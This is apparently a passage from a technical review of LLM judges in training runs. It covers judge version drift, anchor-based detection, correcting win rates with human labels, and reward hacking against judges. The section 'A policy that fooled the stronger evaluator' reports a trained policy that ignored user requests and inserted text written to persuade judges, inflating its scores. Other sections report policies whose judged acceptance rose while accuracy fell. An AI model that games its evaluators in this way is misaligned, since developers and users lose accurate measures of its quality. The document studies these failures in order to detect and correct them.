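The provider of a hosted judge decides what runs behind the model's name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each gave to the first token of its reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per hosted model per year. At that rate, a judge has about a 6% chance of changing during a four-week run. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in hosting companies'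 copies of open-weight models, and none were in the 19 OpenAI models. The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, or show whether a judge's verdicts would differ.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) describes a more dramatic case, but the evidence is weak. An AI agent chose among 11 prompting styles based on GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts. In May 2026, the styles it learned on one type of task strongly affected its choices on another in all eight runs. In June, under the same dated model name, the effect was exactly zero in all eight. It was strong again in late June through a different access service. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced model update. But a procedure this random should rarely give exactly zero eight times, so a fault in the code or the access service is at least as plausible.

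Developers also change the judge themselves, sometimes without noticing. When *Who Drifted* gave the same model stricter scoring instructions, its average scores for chat answers fell by 4 to 15 points out of 100 on four of five criteria. The software that runs the judge can also affect its ratings. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) replaced that software's system prompt with a single line. The share of conference papers that Claude Opus 4.6 rated as acceptable fell from 82% to 57%, while every rating by Opus 5.5 stayed the same.

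The code that reads the judge's reply can also cause drift. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between judges, and the code counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. They did not log how often this happened, so they could not say how much of the result came from the debate. If a new judge version writes longer replies that hit the length limit, a rule like this changes the win rate even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

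Sometimes the developer can't avoid a change of judge. Partway through the study that Sunkavalli (2026) reports in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges. A judge that is itself being trained is also different each time the developer checks the win rate. Yuan and colleagues trained a policy that graded its own outputs, so that judge changed during training, but they used a separate judge to decide when to stop.

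### How drift looks like progress

Suppose a provider updates the judge between looks 6 and 7. Each version of the judge would give the following long-run win rates against the starting model.

| | Old judge version (%) | New judge version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 6 | 58 | 63 |
| Checkpoint 7 | 56 | 61 |

The developer's log shows 58% and then 61%, an apparent gain of three points. Yet both versions agree that the policy got two points worse. With $w^{(v)}_t$ for the win rate of checkpoint $t$ under version $v$, the change in the log is

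$$w^{(2)}_7 - w^{(1)}_6 = \left(w^{(2)}_7 - w^{(2)}_6\right) + \left(w^{(2)}_6 - w^{(1)}_6\right) = -2 + 5 = 3.$$

The first bracket is the change in the policy, as measured by the new version of the judge. The second is drift, which the developer can measure only by having the new version judge checkpoint 6's answers. If the update had lowered win rates by five points instead, a real gain of two points would have looked like a loss of three.

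Judging both checkpoints with the same version always removes the drift term. If the update shifts both checkpoints equally, as here, the developer can use either version. But if the new version rates bulleted lists lower and checkpoint 7 uses more of them, the two versions may rank the checkpoints differently. Each comparison is still consistent, but the developer has to decide which version's ranking to use.

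A win rate is also partly protected from changes in the judge, because the judge compares the policy's answer with the reference's answer. A new version that scores every answer two points lower still picks the same winners. The win rate changes when the new version rewards different qualities, declares more or fewer ties, or makes fewer mistakes. Suppose people prefer the policy's answers 65% of the time. By the earlier formula for judge errors, a judge that is right 75% of the time gives an expected win rate of 57.5%, and one that is right 85% of the time gives 60.5%. Switching to the better judge would move the win rate past a 60% threshold with no change in the policy.

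A change of judge affects the four stopping rules to different degrees. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is the safest, because one version judges both answers at each look. A patience rule is much more vulnerable. If a noiseless run gains half a point per look and an update lowers all later readings by three points, the run goes six looks without a new best, so any patience up to six ends it while it is still improving. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest reading favours those judged by whichever version gives higher readings.

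### What new versions changed

Three studies from 2026 gave old and new versions of a judge the same texts to score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used proposals based on machine-learning papers and three pairs of open-weight models with fixed weights. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 caused the largest disruption. If each version had selected its top 30% of 300 proposals, 59% of the selected set would have changed, compared with 70% for two random selections of that size.

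Much of that turnover was noise, since running the same version twice changed about 45% of the set. The new version also gave 93% of proposals the same score, so tie-breaking decided most of its top 30%. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the spread didn't collapse when the model reviewed code.

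In one of the other two pairs, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. In the other, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small constructed test set, but the difference on the larger pool was too small to distinguish from zero. Developers therefore can't correct for a newer judge in advance by assuming it will be harsher.

Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit points the same way. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 judges each score 977 Portuguese school essays three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift larger than chance would explain:

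| Change of judge | Shift in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Guo found the largest swings, in ratings of papers submitted to the ICLR 2027 machine-learning conference. The judges rated each paper from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as leaning towards acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Re-running the same version on a smaller sample changed the decision on at most five of 24 papers, so chance can't explain the swings.

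The rating scale makes these swings look more extreme. Across 20 models, 473 of 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3, so a modest change in a judge's severity can move a large share of papers across the acceptance threshold. Telling the judges that about 30% of papers are accepted didn't help, as the gap between the two Opus versions on the main sample was then 79 points.

### From scores to win rates

These studies scored texts one at a time, and much of the difference they found would cancel out in a pairwise comparison. A judge that takes 133 points off every essay would still prefer the same essay in any pair. In Sunkavalli's data, the two Sonnet versions that differed by 133 points correlated nearly equally with human scores, at 0.51 and 0.53.

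Changes in how a judge orders papers do affect pairwise verdicts. Guo also asked each judge to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the estimates of Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the two versions would order about 23% of pairs of papers differently. Repeat runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94, so they would order 11% to 16% of pairs differently. Changing the version therefore reordered some papers, but far fewer than the fall in acceptance suggests.

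Even that 23% can't be converted into a shift in win rate, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out and comparing two papers on different subjects is different from comparing two answers to one prompt. Mistral-Small 3.2's scores collapsed, but its comments still identified real differences, so the collapse doesn't show that it would fail at choosing between two answers.

Direct evidence on pairwise judging is mixed. Yang and colleagues tested successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three sets of paired answers with known preferences. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and no change was statistically significant. This is reassuring about small updates, but equally accurate judges can still produce different win rates. Two judges that are each right on 75% of pairs can disagree on up to half the pairs, and one may make most of its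 mistakes in the policy's favour.

Larger changes of judge can shift pairwise results substantially. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 stored pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, and measured how much each judge favoured each company's models relative to the human votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 points lower than the voters did, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 7 points higher, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored them 25 points higher. Switching from Haiku to Sonnet would therefore raise the win rate of Anthropic's models by about 18 points on the same answers, and switching from Haiku to Luna would raise it by about 35. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its difference. These judges are quite different models, so the results don't show how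 much a routine update would change a win rate.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

*Who Drifted* proposes a way to tell whether a falling score comes from the system being monitored or from the judge. The method is designed for a product already in use, where a strong judge scores a sample of a continuous stream of answers.

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed set of anchors, which are answers that people have already scored. The judge scores them all, and the team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
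2. During monitoring, after every fifth item in the stream, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random.
3. One e-process, a running measure of evidence that the team can check at any time, tracks whether the gap on the anchors has moved from its starting value. It covers five scoring criteria in two directions. Those ten tests share a 10% allowance for false alarms, so the evidence on any one of them must reach 100.
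4. A second set of e-processes tracks whether the quality of new answers has fallen, on five criteria in six topics. These 30 tests share their own 10% allowance, so the evidence must reach 300.
5. If only the anchors raise an alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the new answers do, the system changed. If both do, the verdict is "judge" as long as the anchor alarm came first or followed within a set number of items, called the guard window. Otherwise it is "system".

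The anchors never change, so a better or worse product can't affect the judge's scores for them. If the judge stays the same, the chance of wrongly blaming it is at most 10%, however long monitoring continues. The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which can set off the system alarm before there is enough evidence from the anchors.

The tests used simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the change came after item 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the method detected this in all 60 streams of chat answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection was slow, typically taking about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores. With only 50 anchors and one anchor re-scored every 20 items, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 streams for each type of text. It never attributed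 this change to the system, partly because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

The stricter scoring prompt is a harder test because it gives good answers lower scores. The table shows the number of streams, out of 120 for each type of text, in which the method wrongly identified the system as the cause of a change in scores. In half of the streams, the system had also got worse.

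| Guard window (items) | Chat answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 5 |
| 150 | 18 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 | 0 |

The prompt lowered scores for summaries further, so the anchors triggered the alarm sooner. A wider window delays the verdict when the system really has gotten worse. A verdict of "judge" also doesn't rule out that the system got worse at the same time, so the team has to check that separately.

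*Who Drifted* tested the same anchor scores with what it describes as the usual practice, a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps, repeated at the 5% level after every new score. On unchanged streams, this test had a false-alarm rate of 75% for chat answers, the figure mentioned earlier, and 67% for summaries, compared with 3% on both for the e-process. A traditional change detector, with its threshold tuned on unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% or less but caught the lenient judge in only 8% of the chat streams.

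In a simpler version that a training run can use, the developer stores a fixed set of answer pairs, called anchors, and has the current judge compare them all at each look, before reading the new checkpoint's win rate. The anchors don't need human labels to show that the judge has changed. The human score on a fixed pair stays the same, so any change in the gap between the judge's score and the human score comes from the judge, and the judge's original verdicts can serve as the baseline. Human labels are still necessary to tell whether the new judge is better or worse.

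Counting changed verdicts reveals drift sooner than tracking the anchors' average win rate. Suppose an update changes 20% of verdicts and moves the win rate by three points. On 253 stored pairs, the change in the win rate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the shift could easily be chance. But the updated judge would change about 51 of the 253 verdicts, while an unchanged judge with a 5% flip rate, like Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ayyagari's main experiment, would change about 13 between runs.

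### Remedies and their costs

Developers can prevent drift most directly by downloading an open-weight judge and running it on their own hardware. Zhang and Yang identified each model by a code that pins the exact version of its files. Developers also have to keep the serving software, the prompt, the sampling settings and the code that reads the verdicts unchanged. Running the judge themselves takes computing power and rules out closed models, which may be better judges. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't give the same protection, since Chauvin and colleagues found most of the suspected changes in models hosted this way.

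With a hosted judge, the developer can at least detect changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter test would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the hosted models they could reach on OpenRouter supplied the probabilities it needs. It also can't detect edits to the developer's own judging prompt. Re-judging stored pairs tests the whole pipeline, but requires a few hundred extra judgments each time.

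A developer who stores every answer can correct the record of win rates after the judge changes. The developer should keep the prompts, both models' answers and the order in which the judge saw them. Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping the judge's raw replies, whether the code could read each one, and how it handled ties and failures. With 20 checkpoints and 253 prompts, there are about 5,000 policy answers, which take up very little space.

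The developer can then have one judge version compare all the checkpoints again, without generating new answers. This works even if the old version is no longer available, because the new one can judge the old answers. Twenty checkpoints on 253 prompts, judged in both orders, need about 10,000 judgments. Han and Kim paid about $157 for at least 50,000 judgments, many from low-cost models, so at their prices the run would cost about $30.

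In *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for extracting data from chemistry papers. The judge's criteria changed after each round to target recurring errors, so scores from different rounds were not comparable. At the end, they froze the last set of criteria and re-scored every saved checkpoint with it. The checkpoints chosen this way beat the final ones by 2.1 and 3.3 points on two separate scoring guides written by experts. They used only two documents to make each choice, so luck may have played a large part. The frozen criteria were consistent across checkpoints but not neutral, because they came from errors in the same run.

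Re-judging after the run can correct the choice of checkpoint, but it can't recover the checkpoints that training would have produced if a false alarm hadn't stopped it. When a stopping rule triggers, the developer should have the current judge compare the best and latest checkpoints again on the stored answers before ending the run. This takes about 1,000 judgments, with the answers shown in both orders, and avoids ending a good run because the judge was updated.

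For a planned change of judge, Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 calls on 48 anchors. If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it. If it reorders the anchors more than repeated runs of one version do, the team should re-score the old items. If only the average has moved, correcting the old scores may be enough. Zhang and Yang set these cut-offs after seeing most of their data. A trial with so few anchors can also misestimate the size of a shift. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the larger pool.

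### Answers unlike the anchors

Anchors can mislead when the policy's answers no longer resemble them. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. A policy that improves during training could move from weak answers to strong ones. Anchors taken from early checkpoints would then make the judge look stricter even though it had become more lenient on the policy's current answers. Adding stored answers from later checkpoints to the anchors helps.

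Fixed anchors can't reveal an error that the judge has always had but that appears only on new kinds of answers. The anchors measure the average change

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a=1}^{k}\left(J_{\text{now}}(a) - J_{\text{start}}(a)\right),$$

where $J(a)$ is the judge's score for anchor $a$. If the judge hasn't changed, this is zero apart from random verdict flips, whatever the policy has learned to write. Suppose the judge has always overrated answers that end with a confident summary, and no anchor has one. If the policy starts adding such summaries, its win rate rises and the anchors stay flat. A developer who takes the flat anchors as proof that the judge is reliable will accept the rise as real.

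Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn of the same gap in tests of search engines, where researchers check a judge on older systems and then trust it on new ones. In one example, the judge stayed the same, but the search systems changed by using it to reorder their results. The judge then disagreed with people about which system was better on 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people. Checking the judge against human labels on old search results would not have revealed this. To find such errors during training, people have to label some of the latest checkpoint's answers, and do so again as the policy changes.

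## When training exploits the judge's errors

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including habits that the judge overrates, so even an unchanged judge can become less accurate during a run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Superficial signs of quality then dominate the score.

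### How the judged rate can rise while the human rate falls

Let $W_t$ be the human win rate of checkpoint $t$ and $w_t$ the judge's long-run win rate. The judge's bias $b(t)$ is the difference between them:

$$w_t = W_t + b(t).$$

Suppose the judge recognises a share $q$ of the checkpoint's true wins, and wrongly counts a share $f_t$ of its true losses as wins. Then

$$b(t) = f_t(1-W_t) - (1-q)W_t.$$

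In the hypothetical run below, the reference is the starting model, $q$ stays at 80%, and the policy gradually learns to win on prompts where it should lose.

| Checkpoint | Human win rate (%) | Losses counted as wins, $f_t$ (%) | Judge's win rate (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 20 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 20 | 53.6 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 62 | 35 | 62.9 | +0.9 |
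| 4 | 58 | 50 | 67.4 | +9.4 |
| 5 | 54 | 65 | 73.1 | +19.1 |
| 6 | 48 | 75 | 77.4 | +29.4 |

The bias is negative at first because ordinary judge errors pull win rates towards 50%. The human win rate then peaks at checkpoint 3, but the judge's win rate rises at every checkpoint. A patience rule therefore never stops this run, and a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest judge win rate gets checkpoint 6, which people like less than the starting model.

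Increasing the number of prompts from 253 to 25,300 cuts the standard error at checkpoint 6 from 2.6 points to 0.3, but the reading still centres on 77.4%. A stricter threshold can lead to a worse checkpoint. A 60% threshold stops the run at checkpoint 3, while a 70% threshold stops it at checkpoint 5, which is 8 points worse by human judgment. A valid sequential test limits the chance of wrongly concluding that $w_t$ exceeds 50%. At checkpoint 6 that conclusion is correct, even though people prefer the starting model.

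When a developer compares two checkpoints, the judge's bias cancels out only if it is the same for both. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 6, the human win rate falls by 14 points while the bias grows by 28.5, so the AI-judged win rate rises by 14.5.

The bias cannot exceed $1-W_t$, because the judge can give undeserved wins only on prompts that the checkpoint really lost. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) derives the same limit for a judge that marks answers right or wrong, and tests it by training Qwen3 models on school mathematics with their own verdicts as labels. Zhou suppressed the models' written reasoning to keep their accuracy low, and the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate then rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the models could write out their reasoning and began with 76% to 88% accuracy, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was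 only 9 to 13 points.

### Proxy and gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this gap carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model.

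The gold score rose, peaked and fell, following the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO. The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so the gap between the two scores grew faster than that square root. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Random noise in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected.

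Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so the results can show how a policy exploits the difference between two models, but not how far the gold model differs from people.

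### Whether the monitoring judge is independent

How well a judge can monitor a run depends on whether it shares the errors that the policy is learning to exploit. The monitoring judge may be the one that supplies the training reward, a judge related to it (for instance, through shared training data), or an independent judge, whose errors don't grow as the policy learns to score higher with the reward judge. The next table shows the invented run as each judge would measure it. For the related judge, $f_t$ rises a third as much as for the reward judge, and for the independent judge it stays at 20%.

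| Checkpoint | Human win rate (%) | Reward judge (%) | Related judge (%) | Independent judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| 2 | 60 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 62 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| 4 | 58 | 67.4 | 59.0 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 54 | 73.1 | 59.3 | 52.4 |
| 6 | 48 | 77.4 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

The independent judge's win rate understates the early gains but peaks at the right checkpoint. The related judge's win rate levels off at about 59%, which looks like a harmless plateau, and is highest at checkpoint 5.

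In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later checked the same answers against the same criteria. In all four main runs, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation before it, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, the panel's score peaked midway. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the training and panel scores rose together. A developer who saw only the training score couldn't have distinguished the GPT-4o-mini runs from the GPT-OSS-120B runs.

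In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 combinations of model and judge. By the end of training, the judge accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found the same pattern in DPO when a small reward model both labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate. Win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

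Using a different model as the monitoring judge doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent of the training judge's. Zhou had other judges, which had played no part in training, mark the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from before and after training. All of them accepted more wrong answers afterwards.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | After (%) | Rise relative to the training judge's |
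|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 65 | 91 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59 | 83 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 | 77 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 | 0.35 |

The rise was smaller for judges from other model families, but it appeared in all of them. Even when the smallest Qwen judge, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55% of wrong answers passed, up from 44%. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's cut false acceptances from 72% to 1%. This remedy suits questions with one checkable answer, but it doesn't carry over directly to a judge that compares two essays.

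In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a more independent monitor, which graded a separate set of questions every 20 steps. On hard medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in Claude would shift all its scores up or down, so it couldn't explain why they fell while the training judge's rose. They accept that Claude's errors might also have changed with the policy. Claude cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so using it was affordable every 20 steps but not for every training answer.

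The proposed remedy, dropping some criteria at random from the reward at each step, raised scores late in training by up to 7 points, but it raised the largest model's peak score by at most 2.3 points. A developer who could recognise the peak would therefore get much of the benefit by stopping training there.

Independence also depends on what the judge is asked. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the training criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. A strong monitor that applied the same criteria as the reward would have missed this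 decline in overall quality.

Sometimes the gains remain when different judges score the model. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) re-scored its trained policy with two judges from other model families, neither of which was given any of the training criteria, and still found an improvement.

It is also hard to predict which reward judge will produce the best policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GPT-OSS-20B as judge and evaluated them with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, asking the training judge for a score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false made it less accurate. Yet across medicine and science, the policies trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the finer scale distinguished between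 more answers. The two judges come from the same model family, so some of this improvement may reflect shared errors.

### A policy that fooled the stronger evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) shows that even a stronger evaluator can fail badly. The study used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger evaluator, or gold judge, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. These smaller models served as reward judges for training policies, and the gold judge scored each policy on 1,000 held-out prompts.

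Policies trained with reward judges that scored without reasoning first came to receive nearly perfect scores from those judges, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger reward judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. When the reward judges reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept improving too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the best-scoring policy, which was trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy had stopped doing what users asked, and in every answer it wrote text designed to persuade a judge that the answer was good. The gold judge still failed to detect this behaviour after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about it.

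The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 was the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline's. In creative writing, the policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it won 39% of the time.

The gold judge was less independent than it seemed, because the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the written reasoning, the gold judge's scores for the resulting policies fell late in training, as they had with the simpler judges. Yet the two kinds of 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed test set, at 85.1 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement on existing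 answers was therefore a poor guide to what a policy would learn to exploit. Reading a few dozen answers from each candidate checkpoint takes little time and would have exposed this policy at once.

### Selection as a source of pressure

A judge that supplies no reward still influences the result if it chooses the checkpoint. Suppose the human win rates of $K$ checkpoints have standard deviation $\tau_W$, the judge's biases have standard deviation $\tau_b$, and the two have correlation $r$. If both are normally distributed, the checkpoint with the highest judged rate is expected to beat an average one, by human standards, by

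$$m_K\,\frac{\tau_W^2 + r\,\tau_W\tau_b}{\sqrt{\tau_W^2+\tau_b^2+2r\,\tau_W\tau_b}},$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum used earlier for the winner's curse. This holds even with unlimited prompts, because the formula contains no sampling noise.

Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, with a 1-point spread in quality, a 2-point spread in the judge's bias, and no correlation between the two. The chosen checkpoint then beats the average by 4.2 points when the judge rates it, but by only 0.8 points when people do. If the correlation is −0.8, because the policy gets worse as it learns to exploit the judge's errors, the chosen checkpoint is 0.8 points worse than average. The chosen checkpoint is worse than average whenever the correlation $r$ is below $-\tau_W/\tau_b$, where $\tau_W$ is the spread in quality and $\tau_b$ is the spread in bias.

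Selection still puts much less pressure on the judge than training does. Choosing the best of $n$ independent samples shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 2.0 nats for one choice among 20. In two of Wang's combinations, the policy had moved by 5 to 16 nats per answer when the judge's false acceptance rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. The comparison is rough because checkpoints from one run aren't independent samples. Each choice also adds pressure when a team uses the same judge to choose checkpoints, learning rates and reward designs over many runs.

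### Correcting the win rate with human labels

Human labels measure the judge's bias directly. Suppose the judge alone compares answers on $n$ prompts, and both the judge and people compare answers on another $\ell$ prompts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* analyses two ways to combine the results.

The error-rate correction uses the labelled prompts to estimate $q$ and $f$, then solves the earlier equation for the human win rate:

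$$\hat W = \frac{\hat w - \hat f}{\hat q - \hat f}.$$

The denominator is the quantity that Fiedler calls $J$. A prediction-powered estimate instead subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled prompts:

$$\hat W = \hat w - \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}(s_j - h_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the judge's verdict on prompt $j$ and $h_j$ is the human one, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Take checkpoint 5 of the invented run. On 200 labelled prompts, people prefer the checkpoint 108 times and the judge prefers it 146 times, so the judge overstates the win rate by 38/200, or 19 points. On 2,000 other prompts, the judge's win rate is 73.1%. The corrected estimate is 54.1%, close to the true 54%.

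A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat W = \bar h + \lambda(\hat w - \bar s), \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n+\ell}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar s$ are the human and judged win rates on the labelled prompts. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 labels and 2,000 other judgments.

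| Estimate | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Error-rate correction | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| Prediction-powered | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 2.9 | 3.5 |

At checkpoint 1, the judge's 2,000 verdicts add as much precision as 96 more human labels would. By checkpoint 5 they add almost nothing, and two of the three methods do worse than using the human labels alone. The tuned version is the safest choice because $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the judge stops tracking human preferences.

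Even without over-optimisation, AI judgments can often replace only a small share of human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences between models' answers. If a judge with that agreement rate were equally accurate on wins and losses, and the human win rate were near 50%, unlimited judgments would replace only about 13% of the human labels.

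### Why an early correction fails later

Labels from early checkpoints describe the judge's errors on early answers. At checkpoint 1, $q$ is 80% and $f$ is 20%. Applying those rates to checkpoint 5 gives

$$\hat W = \frac{0.731-0.20}{0.80-0.20} = 88.5\%,$$

when the human win rate is 54% and the uncorrected reading is 73.1%. The old correction stretches every win rate away from 50% to undo ordinary judge errors, so it magnifies the new bias too. An old prediction-powered correction does less damage. It adds the 2.4 points by which the judge understated checkpoint 1, and gives 75.5%.

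Error rates can change this much in real runs. In one of Wang's pairings of judge and policy, the judge accepted 45% of wrong answers at the start and 99% in steps 101 to 150. Even for the most accurate judge in the study, paired with the same policy, the rate rose from 16% to 47%.

Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can also rank the models in the wrong order. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other on biology questions, but two judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both scores with error rates from one shared set of labels put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The tuned prediction-powered method, which used separate labels for each model, ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

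To catch such failures, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes labelling a small sample of each new policy's answers and testing whether the corrected scores still match the labels on average. If they don't, the developer fits a new correction or doesn't report an average score for that policy. In the paper's experiments, a correction fitted to one model still worked for three similar ones. It overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31, which the test detected. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that the test works with labels from a stronger model, but not whether it works with human labels.

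Small audits can miss moderate shifts in the judge's bias. Even if the old bias is known exactly, an audit needs about 160 human labels to detect a 10-point change 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test, assuming the judge disagrees with people on a fifth of prompts. If it disagrees on a third, the audit needs about 250.

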